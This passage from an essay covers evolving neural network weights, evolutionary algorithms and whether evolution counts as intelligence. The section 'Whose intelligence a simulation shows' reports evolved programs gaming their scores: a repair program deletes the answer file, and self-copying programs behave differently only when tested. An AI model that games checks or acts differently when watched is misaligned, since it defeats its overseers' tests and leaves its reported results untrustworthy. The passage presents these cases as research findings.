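Kitano doubted the claim that genetic algorithms could beat backpropagation. He complained that Montana and Davis had described their version of backpropagation too briefly and that other researchers could not get the sonar data. He used public test problems and included quickprop, a faster variant of backpropagation. In one problem, a network had to pass 16 patterns through only four hidden units and reproduce them at the output. The genetic algorithm needed 1,950 offspring on average to reduce the error to a tenth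 of its maximum, while quickprop needed 7.2 passes through the data. Kitano counted two offspring as one pass, which made quickprop about 135 times faster.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Montana and Davis's genetic algorithm beat plain backpropagation and Whitley's matched it, but Whitley's group also found their method much slower than cascade correlation, another improved method. So on networks of a few hundred weights, a well-designed genetic algorithm could compete with the backpropagation of 1986, but not with the better methods available by 1990.

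### Two good parents with bad offspring

Recombination also has a problem that is particular to networks. Take the perfect child of P and Q, call it C, and exchange its two hidden units along with all their connections. The result, D, computes exactly the same function:

| | $w_1$ to $w_3$ | $w_4$ to $w_6$ | $w_7$ to $w_9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2.1, 1.7, −0.9 | 1.4, 1.2, −2.0 | 1.5, −2.2, −0.6 |
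| D | 1.4, 1.2, −2.0 | 2.1, 1.7, −0.9 | −2.2, 1.5, −0.6 |

Suppose crossover cuts both lists after the third weight and swaps the ends. One child gets two copies of the unit that detects at least one 1, and the other gets two copies of the unit that detects two 1s. Both children output 0 for every input, so they are right only half the time, even though both parents were always right.

A layer of $n$ hidden units can be put in $n!$ orders without changing what the network computes. If the units use tanh, we can also reverse the sign of every weight into and out of any unit, because $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$ and the two reversals cancel. That gives $2^n$ versions of each order. Ten units therefore have $10! \times 2^{10}$, or about 3.7 billion, different lists of weights for the same function. Two parents can also solve a task using hidden units that have no counterparts in the other parent,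 and Branke thought this made the problem worse.

This problem may matter less in practice than the arithmetic suggests. Montana and Davis wrote a form of recombination that ran both parent networks on a set of inputs, matched hidden units that responded alike, and reordered one parent's units before mixing the weights. It did little better than mixing weights without matching units. One likely reason is that after a few generations most of a small population descends from the same few ancestors and shares their ordering. That would also explain why Whitley did better with 50 lists than with 5,000. Some researchers avoided the problem by giving up recombination.

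### The ants of Genesys

Around 1990, a group at the University of California, Los Angeles, evolved a far larger population of networks. *The Genesys System*, by Jefferson, Collins and colleagues, describes simulated ants that had to follow a broken trail of 89 squares on a 32-by-32 grid. The trail began with simple corners and ended in scattered squares. An ant could sense only whether the square ahead was part of the trail. At each of 200 time steps, it could move forward, turn left, turn right or do nothing, and its score was the number of trail squares it crossed.

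Each ant's network had five recurrent hidden units that were either on or off, which gave it up to five bits of memory. The program encoded each network as a string of 448 bits and started with 65,536 random strings. In every generation, it kept the best 1 to 10 per cent of the ants, depending on the run, and bred a new population of 65,536 from random pairs of them, with some mutation. The ants did not learn during their lives. After 100 to 200 generations, many ants followed the trail almost perfectly.

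In one typical run, the best score rose from 46 in the first generation to the 80s by generation 18, and reached the maximum of 89 in generation 94. By then the program had tried about 6 million networks. Jefferson and colleagues also scored 1.37 billion random networks, more than 200 times as many, without breeding from any of them. About 68 per cent scored zero, and the best scored 82. This is good evidence that repeated selection and breeding did more than discard poor networks.

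Every ant faced the same trail from the same starting point, so a network could score 89 without being able to follow any other trail. The group also evolved ants controlled by finite-state machines, like Fogel's, and one of these turned left by making three right turns. The trail's first three corners all went right, so its ancestors had needed right turns before left ones. The finite-state machines consistently evolved a little faster than the networks, and nobody found out why. The group estimated that a skilled person could have designed a perfect machine in an hour or two.

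### Blondie24 and the question of expert knowledge

In the late 1990s, Kumar Chellapilla and David Fogel evolved a network to play checkers. In 1999 they entered it on an internet games site, where it later used the screen name Blondie24. The network scored board positions. It received 32 numbers, one for each playable square: 1 for the program's own pieces, −1 for the opponent's, 0 for an empty square, and $K$ or −$K$ for kings. The first hidden layer had 91 units, each connected to one square patch of the board, from 3 by 3 squares up to the whole board. Two further layers of 40 and 10 units led to a single output, the score, which was higher for better-looking positions. Evolution set the network's 5,046 weights and the value of $K$.

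A conventional minimax search chose the moves. It examined every legal sequence of moves several turns ahead, used the network to score the resulting positions, and picked the move that led to the best score assuming the opponent's best replies. The search looked four moves ahead during evolution, two by each side, and further in games against people.

The population consisted of 15 parents, each with one offspring made by adding noise to every weight. Each list of weights also carried its own noise scales, which its offspring inherited with mutations, so the program did not need the one-fifth rule. Each of the 30 networks started five games against randomly chosen members of the population, scoring 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −2 for a loss. The program selected the 15 networks with the highest totals as the next parents, using no record of which games each had won. After 840 generations,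 or about 126,000 games, the best network played 165 games against people online and earned a rating of 2048, higher than 99.61 per cent of the site's players.

Chellapilla and Fogel presented the program as an expert player evolved without human expertise, and Fogel later used it in his argument about what counts as intelligence. The claim is fair in one sense. Chinook, the strongest checkers program of the time, relied on a scoring formula tuned by people, stored openings and a database of solved endgames, and Blondie24 had none of these. (It was also much weaker than Chinook, and beat only a handicapped version.)

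But its designers did supply some knowledge of the game. They chose minimax search, which plays reasonable checkers with almost any sensible way of scoring positions. They divided the board into patches, which gave the network information about which squares were neighbours. They also fed the sum of all 32 inputs directly to the output, so every network started with a measure of which side had more pieces, a basic way to judge a position. Chellapilla and Fogel tested a player that only counted pieces, with the same search, and the evolved network did better, so evolution had added something using points alone. Belal Al-Khateeb and Graham Kendall later removed the direct connection and found that the evolved players became weaker.

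### Learning the shape of the noise

Noise with the same scale in every direction works badly when weights depend on one another. Suppose the error rises steeply when the sum of two weights moves away from 1, but changes only gently when one weight goes up and the other comes down by the same amount. The noise has to be small to keep the sum close to 1, so progress in the gentle direction is very slow.

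In the mid-1990s, Nikolaus Hansen and Andreas Ostermeier began to develop an evolution strategy that learns a better shape. It is called CMA-ES, for covariance matrix adaptation. The strategy draws each offspring as

$$x_i = m + \sigma y_i, \qquad y_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, C)$$

where $m$ is the current centre of the search, $\sigma$ is the noise scale, and the matrix $C$ describes how the changes to different weights vary together. After scoring the offspring, it moves $m$ to a weighted average of the better half and adjusts $C$ towards the steps that led to them. In simplified form,

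$$C \leftarrow (1-c)\,C + c\sum_i v_i\, y_i y_i^{\mathsf T}$$

The sum runs over the better offspring, with weights $v_i$ that add up to 1, and $c$ is a small learning rate. (The full method also uses the path that $m$ has taken over several generations.) If good offspring keep raising one network weight while lowering another, the entry of $C$ for that pair becomes negative, and future offspring tend to change the two in opposite directions. In the example, if the error is 100 times as sensitive to a change in the sum as to an equal step in the other direction, the ideal noise is ten times as large in the less sensitive direction, which gives the two weights' changes a correlation of about −0.98.

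CMA-ES became one of the most reliable methods for difficult problems with up to a few hundred variables. It is limited by the size of its matrix, which needs an entry for every weight and every pair of weights, or $n(n+1)/2$ numbers. That is 45 for the exclusive-or network, 12.7 million for Blondie24's, and 500 billion for a network of a million weights, which would fill about two terabytes. Drawing a single offspring takes about $n^2$ multiplications. Each generation provides only a handful of useful steps from which to estimate all the entries, so $c$ has to be very small in large problems, and the number of trials needed to learn the full shape also grows roughly with $n^2$. Later strategies that estimate a gradient from noise usually omit the matrix.

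### Growing networks with NEAT

The work described so far fixed the wiring in advance and evolved only the weights. *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2002) introduced NEAT, which evolves both. The program starts with networks that have no hidden units, so their inputs connect directly to their outputs. Mutations change weights, add a connection between existing units, or put a new unit in the middle of an existing connection. A new unit gets an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight equal to that of the old connection, so at first the network behaves much as before. A network without hidden units can't compute exclusive-or, so NEAT has to add at least one to solve that problem.

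Networks of different shapes are hard to recombine, and NEAT does it with historical markings. The program numbers each new connection when it first appears in the population, and later networks that inherit the connection keep its number. Two connections with the same number therefore have the same origin, and the program can match them without working out what any unit does. When two networks mate, the offspring gets the weight of each matching connection from either parent at random. Of the unmatched connections, it inherits only the fitter parent's. The offspring so has the same wiring as its fitter parent, and it can't end up with two copies of one hidden unit and none of another, as the children of C and D did.

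A new unit also tends to lower a network's score until its weights have adjusted, and ordinary selection would remove the network before then. NEAT therefore groups networks into species according to how many connections they share and how similar their weights are. It divides each network's score by the size of its species, so a species gets offspring in proportion to its members' average score. If an established species has 50 members that each score 10 and a new one has two members that each score 8, the new species gets four offspring for every five in the old one. *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification*, a later paper on NEAT, argues that starting with small networks and growing them lets new behaviour build on old behaviour without destroying it.

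Stanley and Miikkulainen tested NEAT on a harder version of pole balancing, with a long and a short pole on the same cart. When the network received the speeds of the cart and poles, NEAT tried 3,600 networks on average before one kept both poles up for 100,000 time steps. Enforced Subpopulations, a method with fixed wiring, needed a similar number, 3,800. When the network had to infer the speeds from earlier positions, NEAT needed about 33,000 networks, Enforced Subpopulations about 169,000, and an earlier method that also evolved the wiring 840,000. One of NEAT's solutions had a single hidden unit, which fed back into itself and detected whether the poles were falling towards or away from each other.

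They also tested NEAT on the version with speeds, removing one part at a time. Without growth, it failed in 80 per cent of runs. Without species, it failed in a quarter of runs and otherwise took about seven times as long. Without recombination, it always succeeded but needed about 5,600 trials, so mating did help once the program could line up the parents correctly. These results don't establish that growing a network is the best approach, and in 2003 Christian Igel used CMA-ES to evolve a network with fixed wiring for the same task in only about 900 trials.

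NEAT stores every connection separately, so it becomes unwieldy in large networks. HyperNEAT, which Stanley, David D'Ambrosio and Jason Gauci described in 2009, evolves a small network that generates the weights of a large one. Each unit in the large network has a position in space, and the small network takes the positions of two units and outputs the weight between them. A symmetrical or repeating function of the positions produces a symmetrical or repeating pattern of weights. In one experiment, the researchers evolved a network to find the larger of two squares in an 11-by-11 image. They then used the same small network to generate the weights for a 55-by-55 image, with up to 9 million connections, and it still worked without further evolution. Evolution only had to set the few weights of the small network, so the number of weights in the large one is a poor guide to the difficulty of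 the search. Branke had already pointed out that compact encodings favour regular networks, and they have more difficulty with tasks that need irregular weights.

### Why evolved networks stayed small

None of these networks had more than a few thousand weights, except those whose weights HyperNEAT generated. In 1998 Yann LeCun and his colleagues used backpropagation to train a network with about 60,000 weights to read handwritten digits, and in 2012 a network with 60 million weights won the main competition in image recognition.

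The difference comes mostly from how computation grows with the number of weights. A backward pass takes little more computation than a forward pass, however many weights there are. An evolutionary algorithm needs more trials as the number of weights grows, even on Rechenberg's easy landscape, and each trial takes more computation in a larger network, so ten times as many weights require about a hundred times as much computation.

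Large collections of labelled data made this worse. Backpropagation can adjust the weights after every few dozen examples. An evolutionary algorithm has to run every candidate on many more, because the candidate that scores best on so few may only have been lucky. Montana and Davis had mentioned changing training data as a problem for future work.

Some of the original reasons for evolving weights also came to matter less. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a recurrent network that backpropagation could train over long sequences. Smooth or nearly smooth units proved good enough for most purposes. Researchers later found that large networks got stuck in poor solutions less often than people had feared.

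*Evolving Artificial Neural Networks* (Yao, 1999) reviewed many other uses for evolution, such as choosing a network's wiring, inputs or learning rule. Backpropagation could still set the weights in these cases. Branke had thought evolving the weights themselves was most promising for tasks with no gradient information, because no other reliable method existed for them. In 2009 people still evolved weights mainly for such tasks, in games, robot control and simulated animals.

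## Whether the evolutionary process meets definitions of intelligence, 1976–2020

An evolved network stops changing when the evolutionary run ends, so Blondie24, an evolved checkers player, would be no better after a million games than after one. David Fogel, who had helped to evolve it, accepted this and attributed the intelligence to the evolutionary process that set its weights. Similarly, he thought a species in nature could be intelligent even if each of its members was an automaton.

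### The case for calling a species intelligent

Fogel built on the work of Wirt Atmar, whose 1976 dissertation at New Mexico State University was about how intelligence evolved and whether machines could have it. Atmar (2002) argued in a later seminar of the same title, *Speculation on the evolution of intelligence and its possible realization*, that nature has three kinds of intelligence: in species as they evolve, in societies, and in individuals as they learn. He considered them functionally equivalent because each retains behaviours that trial and error has shown to be appropriate. He also pointed out that intelligence does not reside in any one of the human body's roughly 60 trillion cells. By the same reasoning, the stupidity of a single wasp does not establish that its species is unintelligent.

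In *Evolving Solutions that are Competitive with Humans*, Fogel complained that AI researchers had never defined what they were trying to build and had used Turing's imitation game as a substitute. In the original game, a man tries to pass for a woman. Succeeding does not make him a woman, so a computer that passes for intelligent may not be intelligent. Fogel defined intelligence as a system's ability to "adapt its behavior to meet its goals in a range of environments". This is broader than his father's 1966 definition, which also required prediction.

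Fogel's examples were lines of frogs and insects that have acquired camouflage, poison and mimicry, which help them avoid being eaten. No individual animal invented these defences, so Fogel credited the evolving line. In the slides *Accelerating Problem Solving by Combining Machine Learning and Human Learning*, Fogel adds that every adaptive system needs a store of knowledge and something in it that can mutate. A species stores its knowledge in its genes, a society in its culture, and an individual in its brain. Fogel's textbook *Evolutionary Computation*, first published in 1995, has a section called "Evolution as a Unifying Principle of Intelligence".

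We can set out his argument like this:

1. Anything that makes decisions and adapts its behaviour to meet its goals in a range of environments is intelligent.
2. To make a decision is to allocate resources, in pursuit of a goal, when other allocations were possible.
3. An evolving species allocates resources, such as food and places in the next generation, among its variants.
4. It does this in pursuit of a goal, which is survival.
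5. It adapts its behaviour to that goal in a range of environments.
6. Therefore, an evolving species is intelligent.

The first two premises are definitions. The fossil record and living species are good evidence that populations adapt to many environments. The third and fourth premises are more doubtful.

In *Blondie24, Playing at the Edge of AI*, a 2002 review of Fogel's book of the same name, Harley asked where a species makes its decisions. In Harley's example, the wind blows down every tree except one with strong roots, and that tree seeds a new forest. The new forest is better adapted to wind, but Harley saw no decision by the trees or the wind. Fogel could answer that his definition doesn't require a chooser, since soil and light were allocated to one tree's seedlings when they could have gone to others. But a river that splits around a rock also allocates its water. Fogel can exclude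 the river only by requiring a goal, so the argument depends on the fourth premise.

That premise is weak. Fogel attributes the goal of survival to living organisms, but the argument works only if species have it. Survival is a questionable goal even for organisms, since Pacific salmon swim upriver to breed and then die. It is more questionable for a species, because selection among individuals can spread a trait that drives the species extinct.

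We could instead define a process's goal as whatever it reliably brings about. A species would then have the goal of replacing less fit variants with fitter ones, and a rolling stone would have the goal of reaching the bottom of the hill. Fogel's conclusion still holds under this definition, because a species adapts its behaviour and a stone doesn't. However, a system could then be intelligent without representing or wanting anything, and most people who deny that evolution is intelligent would reject that possibility.

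A simulated run avoids the problem because a programmer writes the goal into the fitness function. Harley therefore agreed that Fogel had created an artificial intelligence, namely the program that bred the networks. It had a goal, it kept some networks and discarded others, and the networks improved. Harley noticed that the same reasoning applies to the program that tuned Deep Blue's scoring formula on master games. Fogel had dismissed Deep Blue as no more intelligent than a hammer, so his definition does not set evolution apart from other ways of adjusting a program.

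Harley overstated the range of environments, though. The program played only checkers, against opponents it had evolved itself, and Fogel's team had to build another program for chess.

### The charge of human-centred bias

In *The Anthropocentrism of Intelligence*, Arjonilla and Kobayashi (2019) blamed the slow progress towards general AI on human-centred assumptions. They thought the most important was the failure to recognise Darwinian evolution as an intelligent entity, despite its superior ability to produce biological devices. They would drop the requirement of language, which they considered relevant only in social settings. They would also stop requiring an intelligent agent to have a boundary, because nobody can say exactly where evolution ends and its environment begins.

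Defining intelligence so that it requires language does favour humans, since a crow that bends a wire into a hook to reach food is solving a problem without language. But a definition can exclude evolution without favouring humans. For example, intelligence could mean comparing the likely results of several actions before taking one. Evolution doesn't do this, and neither does a person who sneezes, but a chess program does.

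The boundary is harder to give up, because without it we can't say which thing has the goal, or separate what a system worked out from what someone gave it. Treating impressive devices as proof that an intelligence made them assumes the point in dispute. An opponent could also reply that it is human-centred too to assume that anything which makes complicated, useful things must be thinking, because that is how people make them.

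### Yudkowsky's calculation

Yudkowsky (2007) wrote in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* that evolution is simple enough for us to calculate how stupid it is. He used the plural because many evolutions work at cross-purposes. Fox evolution works against rabbit evolution, and neither can copy venom from snakes.

His main example is a mutation that gives its carriers 3 per cent more children than non-carriers, a large advantage for one mutation. It will probably disappear anyway. Let $q$ be the chance that the descendants of a single carrier never die out, and let $s$ be the advantage, here 0.03. If the number of children follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of $1+s$, the number of children who found lasting lines has a mean of $(1+s)q$. The mutation dies out if that number is zero, so

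$$1 - q = e^{-(1+s)q}$$

When $s$ is small, $q$ is about $2s$, a result that the biologist J. B. S. Haldane published in 1927. The mutation therefore has about a 6 per cent chance of spreading (5.8 per cent if we solve the equation exactly).

If it does spread, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of $1+s$ in each generation. In a population of $N$, this ratio has to rise from about $1/N$ to about $N$, which is a factor of $N^2$. The number of generations is then

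$$T \approx \frac{2\ln N}{s}$$

A mutation with a 3 per cent advantage takes $2 \times 11.51 / 0.03$, or about 768, generations to spread through a population of 100,000, and only 875 to spread through one five times as large. The size of the advantage matters much more than the size of the population. A mutation with a 1 per cent advantage takes 2,763 generations to spread through a million individuals.

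The wait for a mutation can be longer than the time it then takes to spread. Yudkowsky assumes a million individuals and one copying error per 100 million DNA letters per generation, so a particular mutation appears about once in 100 generations. If 6 per cent of these appearances spread, the average wait for one that does is about 1,700 generations.

Traits with several interdependent parts evolve even more slowly. Suppose that gene B gives a 5 per cent advantage, but only to individuals that also have gene A. While 1 per cent of the population has A, the average advantage of B is 0.05 per cent, and its chance of spreading is 0.1 per cent. Once everyone has A, that chance rises to 10 per cent. A therefore usually has to become common first, because of some other benefit, before B is likely to spread. A programmer can write a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon because she can design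 one part to work with others she has not yet written.

In his posts of 2007 and 2008, Yudkowsky treats evolution as an optimiser without a mind. It has no model of the world and no foresight. (The computer scientist Richard Watson thinks that evolution can learn from its past and so has some potential to anticipate, according to the University of Southampton.)

At 25 years a generation, 768 generations take about 19,000 years, but bacteria that divide every half hour get through them in 16 days. The calculation follows one mutation at a time, whereas a sexual population can spread many at once. A reader replied to Yudkowsky that a slow search is still worth running if each trial uses few enough resources, as it may on a computer. Yudkowsky granted in the comments that genetic algorithms could match people at adjusting a shape to meet dozens of criteria, or at writing very short programs,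 but said they were terrible at designing anything larger.

Slowness is also a weaker objection than lack of foresight to calling evolution intelligent. A chess player who took a year to plan each move would still be using intelligence. Slowness counts against evolution only if the definition of intelligence includes efficiency, as Yudkowsky's does.

### Natural and simulated evolution under four definitions

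Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, once collected 71 definitions of intelligence. As *Playing Taboo with Intelligence* explains, they tended to describe an agent interacting with an environment, its success at some goal, and its ability to adapt to different goals and environments. In 2007, Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter combined these features and defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They also wrote it as a formula for the intelligence of an agent $a$:

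$$\Upsilon(a) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu(a)$$

The sum runs over every environment $\mu$ that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward is at most 1. $V_\mu(a)$ is the reward the agent can expect there, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Simpler environments count for more, so one with a 10-bit program has 1,024 times the weight of one with a 20-bit program. No one can compute $K$ in general, so the formula defines intelligence but isn't a practical test for it. Every agent gets some score, which makes intelligence a matter of degree under this definition.

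Natural selection fits the formula badly. We would have to pick an agent, perhaps a population, and decide which events are its actions and what its reward is. A biologist would naturally count descendants as the reward, but in the formula each environment supplies its own reward, and most of those rewards have nothing to do with descendants.

Simulated evolution fits the definition much better. A programmer can encode behaviour as a list of weights, use the reward as the fitness function, and let the evolutionary loop try one candidate after another. The loop should beat random behaviour in many environments. It will do badly wherever one mistake is permanent, because it has to try many bad candidates to find a good one. A single agent has no other members to continue the search after such a mistake, unlike a wild population, which can survive the deaths of its less fit members.

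In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet objected to measuring intelligence by skill alone, since programmers can produce almost any skill by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited practice. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His formula is long, but its general form is an average over tasks:

$$\text{intelligence} \sim \text{average of } \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{built-in knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

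Natural selection started with almost no built-in knowledge but has used an enormous amount of experience. In Yudkowsky's example, about 77 million individuals live and die while one 3 per cent improvement spreads through a population of 100,000. Evolving Blondie24 took about 126,000 games, or about 35 years of play for a person at ten games a day. Blondie24 also started with a search procedure and a board divided into patches, both of which lower its score under Chollet's formula.

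Another definition requires planning. *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, the opening section of a textbook, counts worms and thermostats as agents but says that intelligent action takes account of short-term and long-term consequences. A stricter version would require a system to predict those consequences with an internal model and choose accordingly. Natural selection fails this test because mutations occur whether or not they would be useful, and selection acts only on what has already happened.

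Simulated evolution sometimes meets definitions of intelligence that require predicting outcomes with a model. A program that tries wing shapes in simulated air uses a model to predict how a real wing would behave. A robot could also evolve a sequence of movements in a simulator and then carry out the best one, which is planning in the ordinary sense. But Rechenberg and Schwefel's plate experiment used no model, because they tested every mutation in a real wind tunnel. Even with a model, the basic evolutionary loop uses it only to score changes already made at random, not to choose which changes to try.

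| Definition | Natural selection | A simulated run |
|---|---|---|
| Fogel: adapting behaviour to meet goals in a range of environments | Very wide range, but a goal only in a loose sense | A definite goal, but usually one environment |
| Legg and Hutter: achieving goals in a wide range of environments | No clear actions or reward to score | Some score, but a poor one where mistakes are permanent |
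| Chollet: acquiring new skills efficiently | Very inefficient | Usually inefficient, and often helped by built-in knowledge |
| Planning with an internal model | No | Only when it tests candidates in a model before anyone uses them |

Fogel's definition of intelligence requires a goal and a range of environments. Natural selection has no clear goal, and a simulated run lacks the range of environments. Blondie24's success therefore can't be evidence that a species of wasp is intelligent, because the requirement the program meets most clearly is having a goal, and it is doubtful that the species meets it.

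### Whose intelligence a simulation shows

The results of simulated evolution often surprise the programmer, which is one reason to doubt that the programmer deserves much of the credit for them, though that may still be the case. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), by Joel Lehman and dozens of colleagues, collects examples of such surprises from the researchers who saw them.

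In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks and scored them by their speed. Instead of walking, some evolved tall, rigid bodies that fell over fast enough to score well. When a uniform 5-metre pole topples about its base, its middle hits the ground at about 6 metres a second. Falling is also easier to evolve than walking, because a slightly taller body falls slightly faster, whereas a leg may be useless until the creature can coordinate it with its other legs.

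Westley Weimer's program for repairing software checked a repaired program's output against a file of correct answers. One evolved version passed by deleting the file and producing no output. Charles Ofria wanted to remove mutations that made his self-copying programs copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and eliminated the fast ones. The programs evolved to stop copying when given the test's inputs and kept copying quickly everywhere else.

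Other surprises were useful. Antoine Cully and his colleagues searched for ways a six-legged robot could walk with its feet touching the ground as little as possible. They expected every gait to need some foot contact, but the algorithm found one that needed none, in which the robot turned over and walked on its elbows.

These cases show that programmers don't simply put the answers in, since Ofria was trying to prevent the result he got, but they aren't evidence that the loop understood anything. An engineer who delivered a falling tower when asked for a fast animal would know that she had exploited the wording. The loop has only the score, which doesn't distinguish a loophole from a solution. The collection also consists of stories that researchers found worth telling, so it can't be used to estimate how many runs produced nothing interesting. And a result can be surprising just because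 its programmer didn't think very hard about the score.

Programmers still make choices that decide whether a run works, beginning with the encoding. Suppose a genetic algorithm writes a number from 0 to 15 as four bits, and each bit flips with a probability of 1 per cent. In ordinary binary, 7 is 0111 and 8 is 1000, so mutating one into the other requires all four bits to flip at once, which has a probability of one in 100 million. In Gray code, another encoding, 7 is 0100 and 8 is 1100, so only the first bit has to flip, which has a probability of about one in 100. Switching to Gray code therefore makes this mutation nearly a million times as likely without changing the fitness function.

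The fitness function matters just as much. Dawkins's program for breeding a line of *Hamlet* gave credit for each correct letter, so it could improve one letter at a time. If it had given credit only for the complete line, every other string would have scored zero and selection could not have favoured closer matches.

Some experiments let us estimate how much evolution added to the programmer's contribution. According to Fogel's slides, his team's chess program started with piece values and tables of good squares for each piece, and was already rated 1870 before any evolution. After 7,462 generations, which took seven months on one computer, the evolved version had a 69 per cent win rate against the original. If we treat that as its share of the game points, the usual rating formula puts it about 140 rating points higher.

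The slides also give the evolved player a rating of 2650, based on 16 games against the program Pocket Fritz 2.0. The team measured this rating and the 1870 rating against different opponents, so the direct match is better evidence of how much evolution added than the 780-point difference between them.

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved the "no free lunch" theorem, which people often use to give the programmer more of the credit for what an evolutionary algorithm finds. They showed that, averaged over every possible fitness function on a finite set of candidates, all search procedures that never try the same candidate twice perform equally well. On this average, a procedure that breeds from the worst candidates does as well as one that breeds from the best. For example, suppose there are three candidates and each scores either 0 or 1, which makes eight possible fitness functions.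 Any procedure that tries two different candidates will find a 1 under six of the eight, even if it uses the first score to choose the second candidate.

The theorem is compatible with evolution beating random search in practice. Its average gives equal weight to every function, and in nearly all of them one candidate's score is unrelated to the scores of similar candidates. Real problems are usually more regular. A slightly longer wing has slightly different lift, so a good wing is a useful place to start looking for a better one. In the experiment with trail-following ants, for example, breeding produced a perfect network and a far larger random sample did not.

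The no free lunch theorem applies equally to a human engineer who tries one design after another, so it doesn't show that people have an ability that evolution lacks. William Dembski, an advocate of intelligent design, argued in his 2002 book *No Free Lunch* that evolution can succeed only if an intelligence has supplied it with information about its targets. But the regularity of physics can make similar organisms perform similarly, and the theorem doesn't address where that regularity comes from. Wolpert reviewed the book and found its argument too imprecise to assess mathematically. In 2005 he and Macready showed that the theorem can fail when candidates compete against one another to produce a champion, which is how Fogel evolved his checkers players.

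The theorem implies that no encoding or mutation rule is best for every problem. When a programmer picks one that suits the problem, some of the success comes from her knowledge of the problem. In nature nobody made that choice, but selection has acted on the ways genes build bodies, and these affect which variations a mutation is likely to produce.

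## Whether evolution can learn from its own past, 2009–2026

Mutations occur whether or not they would be useful, which is one reason to deny that evolution is intelligent. But since 2009, several researchers have shown that parts of evolutionary theory use the same mathematics as theories of learning. Some of them conclude that evolution learns, and that this may explain why organisms look so cleverly designed.

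### The match with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule tells a statistician how to revise her confidence in a hypothesis $H_i$ after seeing some evidence $E$:

$$P(H_i \mid E) = \frac{P(H_i)\,P(E \mid H_i)}{P(E)}$$

Here $P(H_i)$ is her confidence in hypothesis $H_i$ before she sees the evidence, and $P(E \mid H_i)$, the likelihood, is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. $P(E)$ is the average likelihood, weighted by her prior confidence in each hypothesis. Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, and Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, independently noticed that the selection recursion has the same form. A type's share of the population corresponds to confidence in a hypothesis, its fitness to the likelihood, and mean fitness to $P(E)$.

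For example, suppose the statistician thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or to come up heads 55 per cent of the time. If she sees one head, her confidence that the coin is biased rises from 0.5 to about 0.524. The share of a type with fitness 1.1 rises by the same amount in one generation against an equally common type with fitness 1.0. After fifty heads in a row, or fifty generations, the figure is above 99 per cent. Fitness can exceed 1 and a probability can't, but *Redefining Fitness* (2025) points out that dividing every fitness by the same number removes this difference without affecting the shares.

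In *Universal Darwinism As a Process of Bayesian Inference*, Campbell (2016) concluded that natural selection is Bayesian inference, because it performs a Bayesian update. Shalizi instead described Bayesian updating as an especially simple case of the equation for selection. His version is safer, because anything that grows in proportion to its size follows the same equation. If we put £100 in an account that pays 10 per cent interest and £100 in one that pays nothing, the first account's share of the money also rises to 0.524 after a year, but nobody would say that the accounts had inferred anything.

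The match also leaves out a good deal of biology. In the prisoner's dilemma, a type's fitness depends on how common each type is, whereas a hypothesis's likelihood doesn't depend on how many people believe it. Chance can also eliminate a useful type from a small population, a loss that has no counterpart in the statistical calculation.

Mutation is a further difficulty because Bayes' rule never raises a hypothesis from zero probability, so it can't introduce a new type. In *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics*, Akyıldız (2017) looked for a statistical procedure that includes mutation. *Connections between sequential Bayesian inference and evolutionary dynamics* matches mutation to the prediction step used in tracking. A navigator tracking a ship first widens her estimate of its position to allow for the distance it may have moved, then narrows it with a new sighting.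 But she bases the widening on what she knows about ships, while mutation spreads a population across types regardless of how the surroundings are changing.

In *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, Iacovacci (2026) thinks mutation makes causal inference a more suitable comparison. He treats each mutation as a natural experiment, with the parent as the control and the mutant offspring as the treated subject. For asexual organisms in a constant environment, he splits the change in mean fitness into Fisher's variance term and the average causal effect of new mutations. If one in a hundred offspring of the two types above carries a mutation that lowers its fitness to 0.8, selection adds 0.0024 to mean fitness and mutation subtracts 0.0025. The split is Price's equation with fitness as the trait, so only the causal interpretation of the second term is new. Randomly assigned treatments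 do make good experiments, but a scientist also draws a conclusion that she can use elsewhere, while a population only ends up with more of one type.

Even where the match with Bayes' rule is exact, the population learns very little. If the surroundings reverse after fifty generations, so that the previously less fit type now has the 10 per cent advantage, the two types need another fifty generations to become equally common again. If the surroundings keep reversing, the population responds no faster the hundredth time than the first. To get better at adapting, it would need a change in which variants appear.

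### What a mutating population can reach

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked which behaviours evolution could reach in a reasonable time. In his model, published in full in 2009, an organism receives $n$ signals from its surroundings, each present or absent, and responds with 1 or −1. An ideal function $f$ gives the best response to every combination of signals $x$. If the organism's actual response is $r(x)$, its performance is the average of

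$$f(x)\,r(x)$$

over the situations it meets. This is 1 if it is always right, −1 if it is always wrong and 0 if it is right half the time. In each generation, the model tests a limited number of mutants on a limited number of situations. One of the clearly better mutants takes over, or, if there are none, one that does about as well as its parent.

Valiant called a class of functions evolvable if some scheme of mutation reaches nearly perfect performance on every function in the class, from any starting point. The numbers of generations, mutants and tests may grow no faster than some fixed power of $n$ and of the accuracy required. (Biologists use "evolvability" more loosely, for a population's capacity to produce useful variation.)

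One evolvable class consists of functions that call for a response only when all of certain signals are present, provided every combination of signals is equally common. For these functions, there is always a route of mutations to higher performance, which is the fraction of cases an organism gets right minus the fraction it gets wrong. Suppose an organism should respond only when signals 1 and 3 are both present. One that always responds is right a quarter of the time, so its performance is −0.5. One that responds to an irrelevant signal alone has a performance of 0. A mutation that swaps the irrelevant signal for signal 1 raises performance to 0.5, and another that adds signal 3 raises it to 1.

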